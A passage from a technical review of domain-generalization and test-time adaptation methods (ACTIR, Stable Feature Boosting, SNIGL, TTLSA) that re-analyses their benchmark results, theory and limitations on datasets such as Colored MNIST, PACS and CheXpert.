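Jiang and Veitch's synthetic data are structured like the running example. The stable feature predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. The unstable one does so 95% and 70% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% in the test domain. Their version of Colored MNIST uses the same rates for color. They compared ACTIR with ERM, IRM and MAML, a method that trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. The table gives test accuracy before and after fine-tuning on 10 labeled target examples.

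| Method | Synthetic, before | Synthetic, after | Colored MNIST, before | Colored MNIST, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 11.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| MAML | 17.1% | 44.0% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| ACTIR | 74.8% | 89.3% | 70.3% | 85.3% |

ACTIR was the only method that did well both before and after adaptation. IRM did not benefit from the labels, probably because its representation retained little color information for the last layer to use. Plots of ACTIR's activations on Colored MNIST suggest that it cleanly separated the stable features from the unstable ones. The units that feed $g$ had the same distribution for both colors, while the distributions of some other units changed drastically with color.

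However, Jiang and Veitch chose the settings for Colored MNIST on a validation domain where color predicted the label correctly only 20% of the time, which favors models that ignore color. A developer whose labeled domains all had the same direction of correlation would not have such a validation domain.

The results on real images are more mixed. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors. On images from a new hospital, ACTIR scored 77.7% before adaptation, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 71.6% for IRM. But Eastwood and colleagues later raised both ERM and IRM to 90.2% by using a lower learning rate and stopping training earlier. They did not retune ACTIR, so it is unclear whether the method has any advantage on this dataset.

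PACS contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Before adaptation, ACTIR was 1 to 3 points better than ERM on photos, art and cartoons, but 3 points worse on sketches. The training images for the sketch test were all in color, and Jiang and Veitch suspect that these images were not diverse enough to show which features were stable. On VLCS, which consists of four photo collections with different class frequencies, ACTIR and ERM were about equal on two collections, and ACTIR was 2.4 and 1.5 points better on the other two.

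### The training objective of Stable Feature Boosting

SFB also learns a stable and an unstable representation together, but it has a separate penalty for instability. Its objective is

$$\min_{\Phi_S, \Phi_U, h_S, h_U^e} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(h_S \circ \Phi_S) + R^e\big(C(h_S \circ \Phi_S,\ h_U^e \circ \Phi_U)\big) + \lambda_S P_{\text{Stability}} + \lambda_C P_{\text{CondIndep}} \Big].$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$, $h_S$ is the classifier on the stable representation, $h_U^e$ is domain $e$'s own linear classifier on the unstable representation, and $C$ is the rule from Theorem 4.4 that combines their predictions.

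The stable risk, $R^e(h_S \circ \Phi_S)$, makes the stable predictor useful. Stability alone would not be enough, because a model with random predictions satisfies the usual invariance condition in every domain (*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, 2025). Such a predictor would also violate the informativeness premise.

The joint risk, $R^e(C(\cdot,\cdot))$, is lower when $\Phi_U$ contains information that improves on the stable prediction. Because $h_U^e$ differs between domains, $\Phi_U$ can include color even though the relation between color and the label changes.

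The stability penalty, $P_{\text{Stability}}$, keeps color out of $\Phi_S$. Without it, the stable risk would favor including color, just as ERM does. SFB usually uses the IRM penalty, but other penalties can replace it.

The last term, $P_{\text{CondIndep}}$, penalizes violations of complementarity between $\Phi_S$ and $\Phi_U$. SFB uses ACTIR's covariance penalty, so it misses the same kinds of violation. If $\Phi_U$ also contained shape, fitting a classifier to the pseudo-labels could fail for the same reason as training on both features together.

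In practice, one network produces both representations as different parts of its output. After training, calibration and adaptation proceed as described earlier.

Eastwood and colleagues set $\lambda_C$, the weight of the conditional-independence penalty, to zero on Colored MNIST because shape and color are independent given the label by construction. Success on this dataset therefore isn't evidence that the penalty works. They also chose the weight of the stability penalty using labeled validation images from the test domain, which they call "far from ideal" but difficult to avoid on this dataset. The experiment therefore used target labels to choose the stable predictor, even though the adaptation step doesn't need them.

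### Stability penalties and leakage

Eastwood and colleagues compared four stability penalties for SFB on Colored MNIST. VREx penalizes differences in average loss between domains, EQRM minimizes a high quantile of the loss across domains, and CLOvE penalizes poor calibration in each domain. All four versions used bias correction, calibration and five rounds of pseudo-labeling. They averaged the accuracies over 10 random seeds.

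| Stability penalty | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 70.6% | 88.7% |
| VREx | 72.5% | 88.7% |
| EQRM | 69.0% | 88.2% |
| CLOvE | 67.0% | 77.0% |

The choice among the first three made almost no difference after adaptation. CLOvE was 2 points behind EQRM before adaptation but 11 points behind afterwards, and its results varied much more between seeds.

One possible cause is leakage, where the supposedly stable predictor retains some unstable information. Suppose the predictor follows shape on most target images, but on a random share of them it follows color, using the relation from training. It still outputs 0.75 for the label it chooses. In the target domain, color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, but the relation is the reverse of the one in training. One round of Algorithm 1 gives the following results.

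| Share of images where the predictor follows color | Accuracy before adaptation | Corrected probability of "5–9" for green (true value 0.90) | Accuracy after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 5% | 71.8% | 0.83 | 90% |
| 10% | 68.5% | 0.76 | 90% |
| 15% | 65.3% | 0.69 | 65.3% |
| 30% | 55.5% | 0.48 | 55.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 0.20 | 10% |

A small leak does not harm the decisions. But once the share exceeds about 11%, the corrected probability falls below 0.75, so color can no longer outweigh the stable prediction and the whole gain disappears. At that point, accuracy before adaptation is about 68%, which is between the averages for EQRM and CLOvE. This may be a coincidence, since Eastwood and colleagues did not investigate why CLOvE did worse, and poor calibration could have a similar effect. Still, the example shows how a two-point difference between stable predictors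 can become much larger after adaptation.

With a larger leak, adaptation makes the predictor worse. At 50%, the pseudo-labels depend so heavily on the old relation between color and label that the algorithm learns the new relation in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to 10%.

### Complementarity in raw and learned features

Jiang and Veitch constructed a synthetic dataset as a counterexample to ACTIR. Eastwood and colleagues reused it under the name CE-DD, for cause-effect data with a direct dependence between the features. Every variable is 0 or 1, and $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The stable feature $X_S$ is a fair coin, and

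$$Y = X_S \oplus A, \qquad X_U = Y \oplus B \oplus X_S.$$

The noise variable $A$ is 1 with probability 0.75 in every domain, so the label is usually the opposite of $X_S$. The noise variable $B$ is 1 with probability 0.95 and 0.8 in the training domains, 0.2 in the validation domain and 0.1 in the test domain.

| Method | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Target labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
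| ERM | 11.6% | 11.6% | 10 |
| IRM | 69.6% | 69.6% | 10 |
| ACTIR | 43.5% | 64.2% | 10 |
| SFB | 74.9% | 88.6% | none |

Eastwood and colleagues report 43.5% for ACTIR and 88.6% for SFB, but ACTIR's figure is from before adaptation. With 10 target labels, ACTIR reached 64.2%, still far below SFB's result without target labels.

SFB's success is surprising because $X_S$ directly influences $X_U$, which violates complementarity. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the violation may be weak in the test domain, or that a weaker condition may suffice. But the violation is strong for the raw features. In the test domain, $X_U$ equals $X_S$ in 90% of cases with label 0 and 10% of cases with label 1. If the two features were independent given the label, these figures would be 60% and 40%.

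A little algebra suggests another explanation. Substituting the formula for $Y$ into the one for $X_U$ gives

$$X_U = X_S \oplus A \oplus B \oplus X_S = A \oplus B,$$

because applying XOR with $X_S$ twice has no effect. Since $X_S$ is a fair coin independent of $A$ and $B$, $X_U$ is independent of $X_S$. It is also independent of the label, because XOR with a fair coin makes $Y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the values of $A$ and $B$.

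The raw feature $X_U$ alone therefore contains no information about the label in any domain. It isn't unstable under the formal definition, because $P(Y \mid X_U)$ is one half everywhere. If Algorithm 1 used it directly, the average of $f_S$ would be 0.5 for both values of $X_U$, the correction would return 0.5, and accuracy would stay at 75%.

Now consider the combination

$$W = X_S \oplus X_U = Y \oplus B.$$

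$W$ matches the label whenever $B$ is 0, which happens 5% of the time in one training domain, 20% in the other, and 90% in the test domain. $W$ is therefore unstable and very informative. Given the label, $W$ depends only on the noise variable $B$, and $X_S$ depends only on the noise variable $A$. Since $A$ and $B$ are independent of each other and of the label, $W$ and $X_S$ are complementary. If $\Phi_U$ computes $W$, CE-DD reduces to the running example, where the stable feature is right 75% of the time and the unstable one can be right 90% of the time.

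Eastwood and colleagues do not report which combination their network learned, so this is only a possible explanation. But accuracy well above 75% is hard to explain if $\Phi_U$ contained only the raw $X_U$. ERM's accuracy of close to 10% also shows that a small network can learn $W$ from these data, because a network can score that low only by following the training relation of $W$ almost everywhere.

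In SFB, the joint risk strongly favors learning $W$. A linear classifier on the raw $X_U$ cannot reduce the joint log loss below the stable predictor's 0.562, but with $W$ the loss can fall to 0.17 in one training domain and 0.42 in the other. The covariance penalty does not favor learning $W$. In the test domain, for example, the covariance between the raw features is +0.15 for label 0 and −0.15 for label 1, so the average is zero even though they are strongly dependent.

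Jiang and Veitch attribute ACTIR's failure to the missing conditional independence, but ACTIR could have satisfied that condition by using $X_S$ for $g$ and $W$ for $h$. Its standard error of 2.6 points over 100 datasets implies a standard deviation of about 26 points, so it probably found the stable feature on some datasets and missed it on others. The training domains were also more alike, with $B$ at 0.95 and 0.8, than in the synthetic data where ACTIR succeeded, which used rates of 0.95 and 0.7.

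Complementarity can therefore hold for learned features when it fails for raw ones. The reverse can also happen, because a network can mix two complementary features into representations that share information. We can't tell whether learned features are complementary just by checking the columns of a table or knowing how the data arose.

### Training domains that are too few or too similar

If color were right 85% of the time in both training domains, it would pass any test of stability, and more training data would not reveal that it is unstable. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study this problem for linear models with Gaussian data. They measure how much the average values of the unstable features, given the stable ones, differ between domains. When this separation, $\gamma$, is zero, the stable part may be impossible to identify even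 with unlimited data. When the shifts come from the label and cover every unstable direction, the number of examples needed per domain scales as

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input, $k$ is the number of stable dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of domains. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

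Colored MNIST follows the same pattern. If color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, the difference is about two standard errors with 100 images per domain. If the rates were 86% and 84%, it would take about 2,500 images per domain to see the difference as clearly.

The penalty must also be weighted heavily enough. Color alone gives a lower average loss than shape alone in the training domains, so the IRMv1 penalty has to outweigh that difference. If we compare only these two classifiers, the penalty weight must exceed about 19 when the rates are 90% and 80%, but about 460 when they are 86% and 84%. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is stable when the training domains are similar.

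Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few diverse domains can be more informative than many similar ones. But the number of domains still limits how many kinds of instability can be detected. If domains differ only in the average values of the unstable features, two domains reveal one direction of change, three at most two, and so on. A network trained on data from two hospitals might learn that image brightness is unstable but have no way to learn that a scanner's texture is unstable too.

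The guarantee for linear regression in *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) also requires more training domains than unstable dimensions. Two domains are enough for one color feature, but an image representation may have hundreds of unstable dimensions, and PACS provides only three training domains at a time. The theorems cover linear models, so they don't prove that learning must fail on PACS, but they offer little reason to expect a clean separation.

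Wong and colleagues also show that common penalties can fail when the stable features are more frequent in some domains than in others. In the earlier example of sharp and blurred scans, the stable predictor's error is 25% in one hospital and 37% in another with more blurred scans. VREx would penalize this difference even though the predictor is stable, but it would not penalize a predictor that used an unstable feature and was wrong 30% of the time in both hospitals. In their setting, IRM can still find the stable predictor with unlimited data, but it needs more examples. They reweight the training cases so that the stable features have the same distribution in every domain, and then compare the losses.

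Colored MNIST doesn't test this weakness, because digit shapes have the same distribution in all its domains. So VREx's good result there may not carry over to hospitals with different patients or equipment.

Developers sometimes don't know which domain each training example came from. To handle this, some methods first guess the domain labels and then apply an invariance penalty. *SAFE* (Mishra and Liu, 2023) reports that such methods are highly sensitive to their settings and to how developers choose the final model. It gives conditions under which a method can extract stable features without domain labels, but notes that identification is not always possible.

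### The cost of finding stable features

Even when the training data are enough to identify the stable features, finding them may take too much computation. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study linear prediction from a list of features. Their condition for identifying the stable set is that adding any misleading feature makes the best linear predictor differ between at least two domains. A feature is misleading here if it helps predict the stable predictor's error, as a grassy background does when the task is to recognize cows.

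One set of features is easy to check by fitting a linear predictor in each domain and comparing the results, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any set has the same nonzero predictor in two domains is NP-hard, even when both distributions are known exactly. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem remains NP-hard when the identification condition holds.

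Zhou and colleagues find a similar gap between what the data determine and what an efficient algorithm can recover, even with only two domains and one stable direction. Their result is more conditional because it assumes that a related search problem is hard, which they do not derive from established results. Both papers make it unlikely that a better penalty or optimizer will solve the problem in general, but they concern the worst case, so finding stable features may not be hard in a typical application.

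Gu and colleagues therefore propose a compromise that requires less computation. It fits one linear model to all the training domains and penalizes each feature according to how much including it can change predictions between domains. A small penalty gives the most predictive model on the pooled data, and a large one gives the stable model if the data identify it and the computation budget is sufficient. Intermediate penalties keep some of the unstable information but fix its relation to the label during training, so unlike Algorithm 1, the resulting models cannot adapt if that relation reverses. They are also a poor source of pseudo-labels, because the unstable information leaks into the labels and can cancel or reverse the gain from adaptation.

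## What the experiments found

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* tested SFB in 2023 on artificial data, where the unstable feature reverses, and on two sets of real images. Adaptation raised accuracy by 14 to 18 points on the artificial data and by two to three points on one set of real images, but hardly at all on the other.

### Artificial data

The anti-causal synthetic data are the same as in the ACTIR experiments, and the unstable feature is right only 10% of the time in the target domain. Eastwood and colleagues trained a small network with 100 random seeds and chose its settings on a validation domain where the unstable feature was right 60% of the time. ERM scored 9.9%. SFB scored 74.7% before adaptation, about the same as IRM, and 89.2% afterward, close to the maximum of 90%. ACTIR had needed 10 target labels to do as well.

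On Colored MNIST, adapting without labels raised SFB's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%. A network trained on labeled target images scored 89.9%, so SFB achieved about nine tenths of the available gain. ERM scored 27.9%, and IRM and the other invariance methods scored 72% or less. A network that saw only grayscale images scored 72.1%, below the theoretical 75%, because it misread some digits.

In this experiment, labeled target images helped choose both the weight of the stability penalty and the range of weights to try. The settings for the adaptation step, such as the temperature and the number of rounds, came only from the training domains. Using target labels therefore probably inflates the 70.6% more than it inflates the gain from adapting. But the gain depends on how accurate the stable predictor is to begin with. In the earlier calculation of leakage, the gain disappeared once that accuracy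 fell below about 68%, and a developer without target labels could easily get a predictor that inaccurate.

### How the gain depends on color

Eastwood and colleagues also varied how often color agrees with the label in the target domain. They compared SFB with ordinary pseudo-labeling, which retrains a whole network on its own predictions. The last column gives the expected accuracy under the earlier rule that the best joint accuracy is the larger of the two separate accuracies, with shape's accuracy taken as 70%.

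| Images where color agrees with the label as in training | ERM | IRM | IRM with pseudo-labeling | SFB | Larger of shape and color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.5% | 70.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 70.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% | 80% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% | 70% |
| 60% | 61.4% | 69.9% | 63.3% | 70.9% | 70% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% | 70% |
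| 40% | 43.5% | 70.1% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 70% |
| 30% | 34.7% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 71.2% | 70% |
| 20% | 25.1% | 69.8% | 76.4% | 79.3% | 80% |
| 10% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% | 90% |
| 0% | 7.6% | 69.4% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 100% |

(The paper calls these rates correlations and labels the last five rows −0.6 to −1.0, but ERM's scores only make sense if −0.6 means 40% agreement, and so on.)

SFB stays within two points of the rule at every level of agreement between color and label. It improves on IRM by a lot when color is very informative in either direction, and by roughly nothing when color agrees with the label in 30% to 70% of images. Its largest loss relative to IRM is 1.7 points, at 40% agreement. This is good evidence that the bias correction can measure how informative color is, at least when complementarity holds by construction.

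Ordinary pseudo-labeling does almost as well as SFB at the extremes but loses about six points in the middle, where color is nearly useless. Retraining the whole network does nothing to preserve its use of shape, so the network can come to rely more on color even when color is a poor predictor. When Eastwood and colleagues retrained only the last layer, accuracy barely changed at any level of agreement.

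The success at the extremes doesn't contradict the earlier argument that a joint predictor learns nothing from its own pseudo-labels, because that argument is about the predictor with the lowest possible loss. A network partway through retraining can rely on color simply because color is easy to detect and predicts the pseudo-labels fairly well.

### Which parts of the method matter

Eastwood and colleagues switched parts of SFB on and off on Colored MNIST, with three random seeds per version.

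| Version | Accuracy in the target domain |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70.6% |
| Adaptation without bias correction or calibration | 78.0% |
| With calibration of the stable predictor only | 80.6% |
| With bias correction only | 83.4% |
| With both | 84.9% |
| With both, two rounds of pseudo-labeling | 87.4% |
| With both, three rounds | 88.1% |
| With both, five rounds | 88.7% |
| Adaptation with true target labels | 89.0% |

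Bias correction and calibration both help, as the theory predicts. Adaptation without the correction left accuracy unchanged in the simplified digit example but added seven points in this experiment. This may be because a real network is less confident about some digits than others, so even an underestimated color signal can decide the least clear ones. But calibrating the color classifier to the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 84.4%.

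Repeating the procedure added almost four points, but the consistency theorem covers only one round. In the running example, the average joint prediction for green images already equals the true share of "5–9" among them after one correct round, so applying the bias correction again overshoots.

Suppose color is right 60% of the time. The first round estimates this correctly, and the joint predictions stay 75% accurate because shape is more reliable. If the joint predictions then replace the stable ones in Algorithm 1, the second round estimates color's accuracy at 87%. The algorithm then follows color whenever the features disagree, and its overall accuracy drops to 60%.

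If color is right 90% of the time, the second estimate is 1.09, which the algorithm clips to 1. The decisions stay the same, but the predictor now assigns them 100% confidence. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it would not have detected this.

The same overshoot may explain why more rounds helped on Colored MNIST. If the first round underestimates color, for instance because of leakage, another round can raise the estimate enough for color to outweigh shape. The expected harm does not appear at 60% agreement in the sweep, possibly because SFB takes only 5 to 20 training steps per adaptation. Still, a developer who needs reliable probabilities should probably stop after one round.

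### Real images

PACS is a fairer test than Colored MNIST because Eastwood and colleagues chose the settings without target labels. For each target domain, they held out each of the three training domains in turn and picked the settings that worked best on average. The table gives mean accuracies over five random seeds. The ACTIR figures show its accuracy before it uses any target labels.

| Target domain | ERM | IRM | ACTIR | SFB before adaptation | SFB after adaptation |
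|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 93.0% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

Adaptation improved SFB's score in all four domains, by 2.1 to 2.9 points. Ordinary pseudo-labeling, applied to IRM, raised the score by 0.8 points on photos but lowered it by 2.7 on sketches. SFB beat ERM by 6.4 points on sketches, but it already led by 4.3 before adaptation, so that part of the lead comes from training rather than from reusing unstable features.

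The reliability of gains this size is unclear because the paper's margins of error, which it describes as standard errors, may be standard deviations. The margins are 0.6 points for photos and cartoons, and between 1.1 and 2.3 for art and sketches. If they are standard errors, the gains on art and sketches are uncertain. On the synthetic data, SFB's margin of error is 2.9 points over 100 seeds. As a standard error, this would imply that single runs typically varied by about 29 points, which is impossible when the average is 89.2% and the maximum is about 90%. If the PACS margins are also standard deviations, the gains are more reliable than the paper's description of the margins implies.

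On the tumor images of Camelyon17, adaptation raised SFB's accuracy from 89.8% to 90.3%, about the same as the 90.2% that retuned ERM and IRM each reached. The version of *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* submitted for review included this dataset in its main table and described the results as mixed. The final version moved the dataset to an appendix.

Eastwood and colleagues explain that we can expect SFB to do well only when enforcing stability improves accuracy in the new domain, for example when IRM beats ERM. On Camelyon17, enforcing stability did not improve accuracy once they used a pre-trained network and tuned it carefully. This is plausible, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) had found something similar. It added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and found that domain generalization methods clearly beat ERM only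 when the correlation was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than an ideal model that ignored the correlation.

However, this explanation does not fit the PACS results. IRM's average accuracy there is only about 0.3 points higher than ERM's, yet adapting SFB added more than two points in every domain. The gain may therefore have little to do with a feature whose relation to the label changed. Adaptation could also help by fitting a new classifier to the style of the target images. Removing the bias correction on PACS would help distinguish these explanations, but Eastwood and colleagues ran their ablations on Colored MNIST.

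### An extension to graphs

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to classifying graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges, in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*. Their method, SNIGL, separates each graph into a stable part and a part whose relation to the label varies. It then uses pseudo-labels predicted from the stable part to learn how the other part relates to the label in the target domain.

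SNIGL also changes how the network chooses the stable part, favoring substructures that are both sufficient for a label (their presence leads to it) and necessary (the label does not occur without them). Some classes have no such substructure. In the paper's toy example, every stable pattern shared by all "grid" graphs also occurs in "house" graphs. The unstable part is meant to help in such cases.

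The table compares SNIGL with the best other method on each test. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

| Dataset | Measure | SNIGL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Motif-Mixed, weaker bias | Accuracy | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| SP-Motif-Mixed, stronger bias | Accuracy | 78.2% | 70.4% |
| GOOD-Motif, new structures | ROC-AUC | 0.775 | 0.697 |
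| GOOD-Motif, new sizes | ROC-AUC | 0.633 | 0.608 |
| GOOD-HIV, new molecular skeletons | ROC-AUC | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| GOOD-HIV, new sizes | ROC-AUC | 0.634 | 0.624 |
| Molsider | ROC-AUC | 0.728 | 0.692 |
| Molbace | ROC-AUC | 0.831 | 0.813 |
| Molclintox | ROC-AUC | 0.932 | 0.916 |

SNIGL came first on every test, but its margins were again largest on artificial data, the two Motif datasets. Some of the improvement also comes from the new way of choosing the stable part. When Chen and colleagues removed the unstable part, performance dropped clearly on Molsider and Molbace but only slightly on Molclintox and GOOD-HIV.

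The published procedure also departs from the theorem in two ways. It gives each graph the most likely label as its pseudo-label, but calculates the pseudo-labels' accuracy as if they were random draws. In the digit example, this makes color look more informative than it is. If color is right 65% of the time, the procedure estimates 80%, so color wrongly outweighs shape and accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. Accuracy falls in the same way whenever color is right between 62.5% and 75% of the time.

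The printed formula for combining the two predictions also adds the log-odds of the base rate instead of subtracting them. In the earlier example of two independent signs of a disease, it gives a probability of 10% instead of 90%. This may be only a misprint, but ROC-AUC would not reveal the mistake, because adding the same constant to all the log-odds leaves the ranking unchanged. The molecular results therefore provide little evidence about whether SNIGL's probabilities are right.

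These results are encouraging for the general approach, but they do not replicate SFB's, because the data, the networks and parts of the algorithm differ. Independent replications of the original experiments are hard to find.

### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

A small gain on a standard benchmark could mean that reuse works badly, or that the benchmark has no strongly predictive feature whose relation to the label changes. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced its own benchmark for spurious correlations, argues that most of the usual datasets test something else. DomainBed, a collection that includes PACS, covers new domains in general, and Colored MNIST is its only dataset about spurious correlations. The common image datasets Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations but no unseen target domains.

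Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) take this criticism further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, concluding that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. On these benchmarks, ERM has the highest accuracy in new domains, and models that do better on data like the training data also do better elsewhere, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". This pattern would be surprising if the models were relying on harmful correlations, because the models that exploited them most should then do well in training and badly in the new domain.

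Averages can also hide such shifts. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, a method that searches a benchmark for groups of similar examples where accuracy on the line does not hold. It found such groups in several widely used datasets. Adaptation could therefore matter for some of a hospital's images even if average accuracy hardly changes, as on Camelyon17. But SFB learns a single relation between the unstable features and the label for the whole target domain, so it might not help a group where that relation differs.

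PACS is also a limited test for current models. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that researchers designed older benchmarks with test images that differ in style from the training images. But the huge collections of web images used to train current models may already include all of these styles. Eastwood and colleagues used ResNet-18, a small network pre-trained on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. Sketches might be much more familiar to a larger model, leaving less for adaptation to improve.

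Newer comparisons do use data with strong spurious correlations. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST with very little unlabeled target data. Most existing methods did poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's own method beat ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Colored MNIST. It favors features that remain predictive across a range of plausible target domains, so it is closer to invariance than to reusing unstable features. Its gain on Colored MNIST is much smaller than SFB's 60 points over ERM, but the two experiments used different amounts of target data, so the figures don't show which method is better.

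## Adapting the joint frequency of label and nuisance factor

SFB must compare several training domains to identify which features are unstable. Sometimes the developer already knows the nuisance factor, such as the color of a digit or the sex of a patient, and has recorded it for every training example. Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA), which Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Invariance* (2022), uses this record, so it can work with a single training domain.

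TTLSA assumes that $p(x \mid y, z)$, the distribution of the input $x$ given the label $y$ and the recorded nuisance factor $z$, is the same in every domain. In Colored MNIST, for example, green fives look the same everywhere, and only their frequency changes. Ordinary label shift assumes that $p(x \mid y)$ is the same in every domain. This assumption fails on Colored MNIST because most images with the label "5–9" have one color in training and the other color in the test domain. But if we treat the pair $m = (y, z)$ as a single label with four values, the distribution of images within each class stays the same, so the problem becomes label shift with four classes.

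The target domain's frequencies of the four combinations of $y$ and $z$ matter most when the input is ambiguous. Suppose an image clearly shows $z = 1$ but fits $y = 0$ and $y = 1$ equally well. The probability of $y = 1$ is then 0.9 in a domain where 90% of the $z = 1$ cases have $y = 1$, and 0.1 in a domain where 10% do. An invariant predictor that treats all four combinations as equally common gives 0.5 in both domains.

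### From labeled pairs to a target prediction

Let $p_s$ stand for probabilities in the training domain and $p_t$ for those in the target domain. The method has five steps.

1. Train a classifier that predicts the pair, $p_s(y, z \mid x)$. If color and label almost always go together in training, a network may learn color and neglect shape. Sun and colleagues therefore train it as if all four combinations were equally common, a technique called logit adjustment, and put the real training frequencies back afterward.
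2. Calibrate the classifier on held-out training data. This is temperature scaling with an extra constant $b_m$ for each combination, so $p_s(m \mid x) \propto \exp(l_m(x)/T + b_m)$, where $l_m(x)$ is the network's raw score for combination $m$.
3. Count how often each combination occurs in training and divide by that frequency. By Bayes' rule, $p_s(m \mid x)/p_s(m)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid m)$, so the developer doesn't need a model that can generate images.
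4. Estimate the target frequencies $\pi_m = p_t(m)$ from $N$ unlabeled target inputs.
5. Reweight the classifier's output with these frequencies and sum over the nuisance factor:

$$p_t(y \mid x) \propto \sum_z \frac{p_s(y, z \mid x)}{p_s(y, z)}\, \pi_{y,z}.$$

Step 4 applies the iterative method of Saerens and colleagues to pairs instead of labels. The method is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and re-estimating their frequencies:

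$$r_{n,m} = \frac{\pi_m\, p_s(m \mid x_n)/p_s(m)}{\sum_{m'} \pi_{m'}\, p_s(m' \mid x_n)/p_s(m')}, \qquad \pi_m \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_{n,m}.$$

Here $r_{n,m}$ is the current probability that input $n$ belongs to combination $m$.

In the running example, suppose 90% of green digits are "5–9" in training but only 10% are "5–9" in the target. Color is visible in the target images, so we need to estimate the share of green images that are "5–9". Judged by shape, 30% of them look like "5–9". Starting from 0.90, EM's successive estimates of the share are 0.81, 0.69, 0.56 and 0.45, and they eventually settle at 0.10.

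The quantity that EM maximizes is

$$\sum_n \log \sum_m \pi_m\, \frac{p_s(m \mid x_n)}{p_s(m)},$$

which is concave in the frequencies, so there are no inferior local peaks to get stuck on. With enough data, the maximum is unique if no distribution $p(x \mid m)$ is a weighted combination of the others. Sun and colleagues state the condition more loosely, as $x$ containing some information that discriminates between the combinations. That isn't always enough. If $x$ is 1 whenever $y$ or $z$ is 1, and 0 otherwise, then $x$ separates one combination from the other three. But those three produce identical inputs, and no number of unlabeled cases reveals their separate frequencies.

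The classifier must also have seen every combination in training, because step 3 divides by each combination's training frequency. When there are many combinations and few target inputs, the estimates can be erratic. Sun and colleagues offer a version with a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds a chosen number of imaginary cases to each combination.

### Colored MNIST and chest X-rays

For Colored MNIST, Sun and colleagues trained a small network on a domain where color and label matched in 95% of images. They then tested it on 21 target domains, where the share of matched images fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. They gave TTLSA either 64 or 512 unlabeled images for adaptation and measured ROC-AUC, averaged over four runs.

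The paper plots the results but does not tabulate them. The ERM curve falls steadily as the target moves away from the training domain. The two invariant methods, logit adjustment without adaptation and ERM on a subsample with equal numbers from each combination of color and label, stay roughly flat. TTLSA's curve is U-shaped. It rises above the invariant curve on both sides and touches it where color and label are unrelated, because color then carries no information about the label.

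SFB's accuracy curve is flat from about 30% to 70% agreement, whereas TTLSA's AUC curve touches the invariant curve at only one point. The difference between accuracy and AUC can explain this. If shape is right 75% of the time and color 60%, adding color leaves accuracy at 75% but raises AUC from 0.75 to 0.79, because it improves the ranking of cases without changing any decision. If color is right 90% of the time, AUC rises to 0.945.

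TTLSA came closer to an "oracle" given the true target frequencies when it had 512 target images instead of 64, because a larger sample makes the estimated frequencies more accurate. In the running example, about 32 of 64 images are green, and by a rough calculation the estimated share of "5–9" among them is typically off by 16 percentage points. With 512 images, it is off by about six.

The medical experiment used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the nuisance factor was the patient's sex. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,376 numbers per image, rather than on pixels. The numbers came from a network that others had pre-trained on chest X-rays. A linear classifier could predict sex from them with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.861 for effusion, so sex was an easy shortcut.

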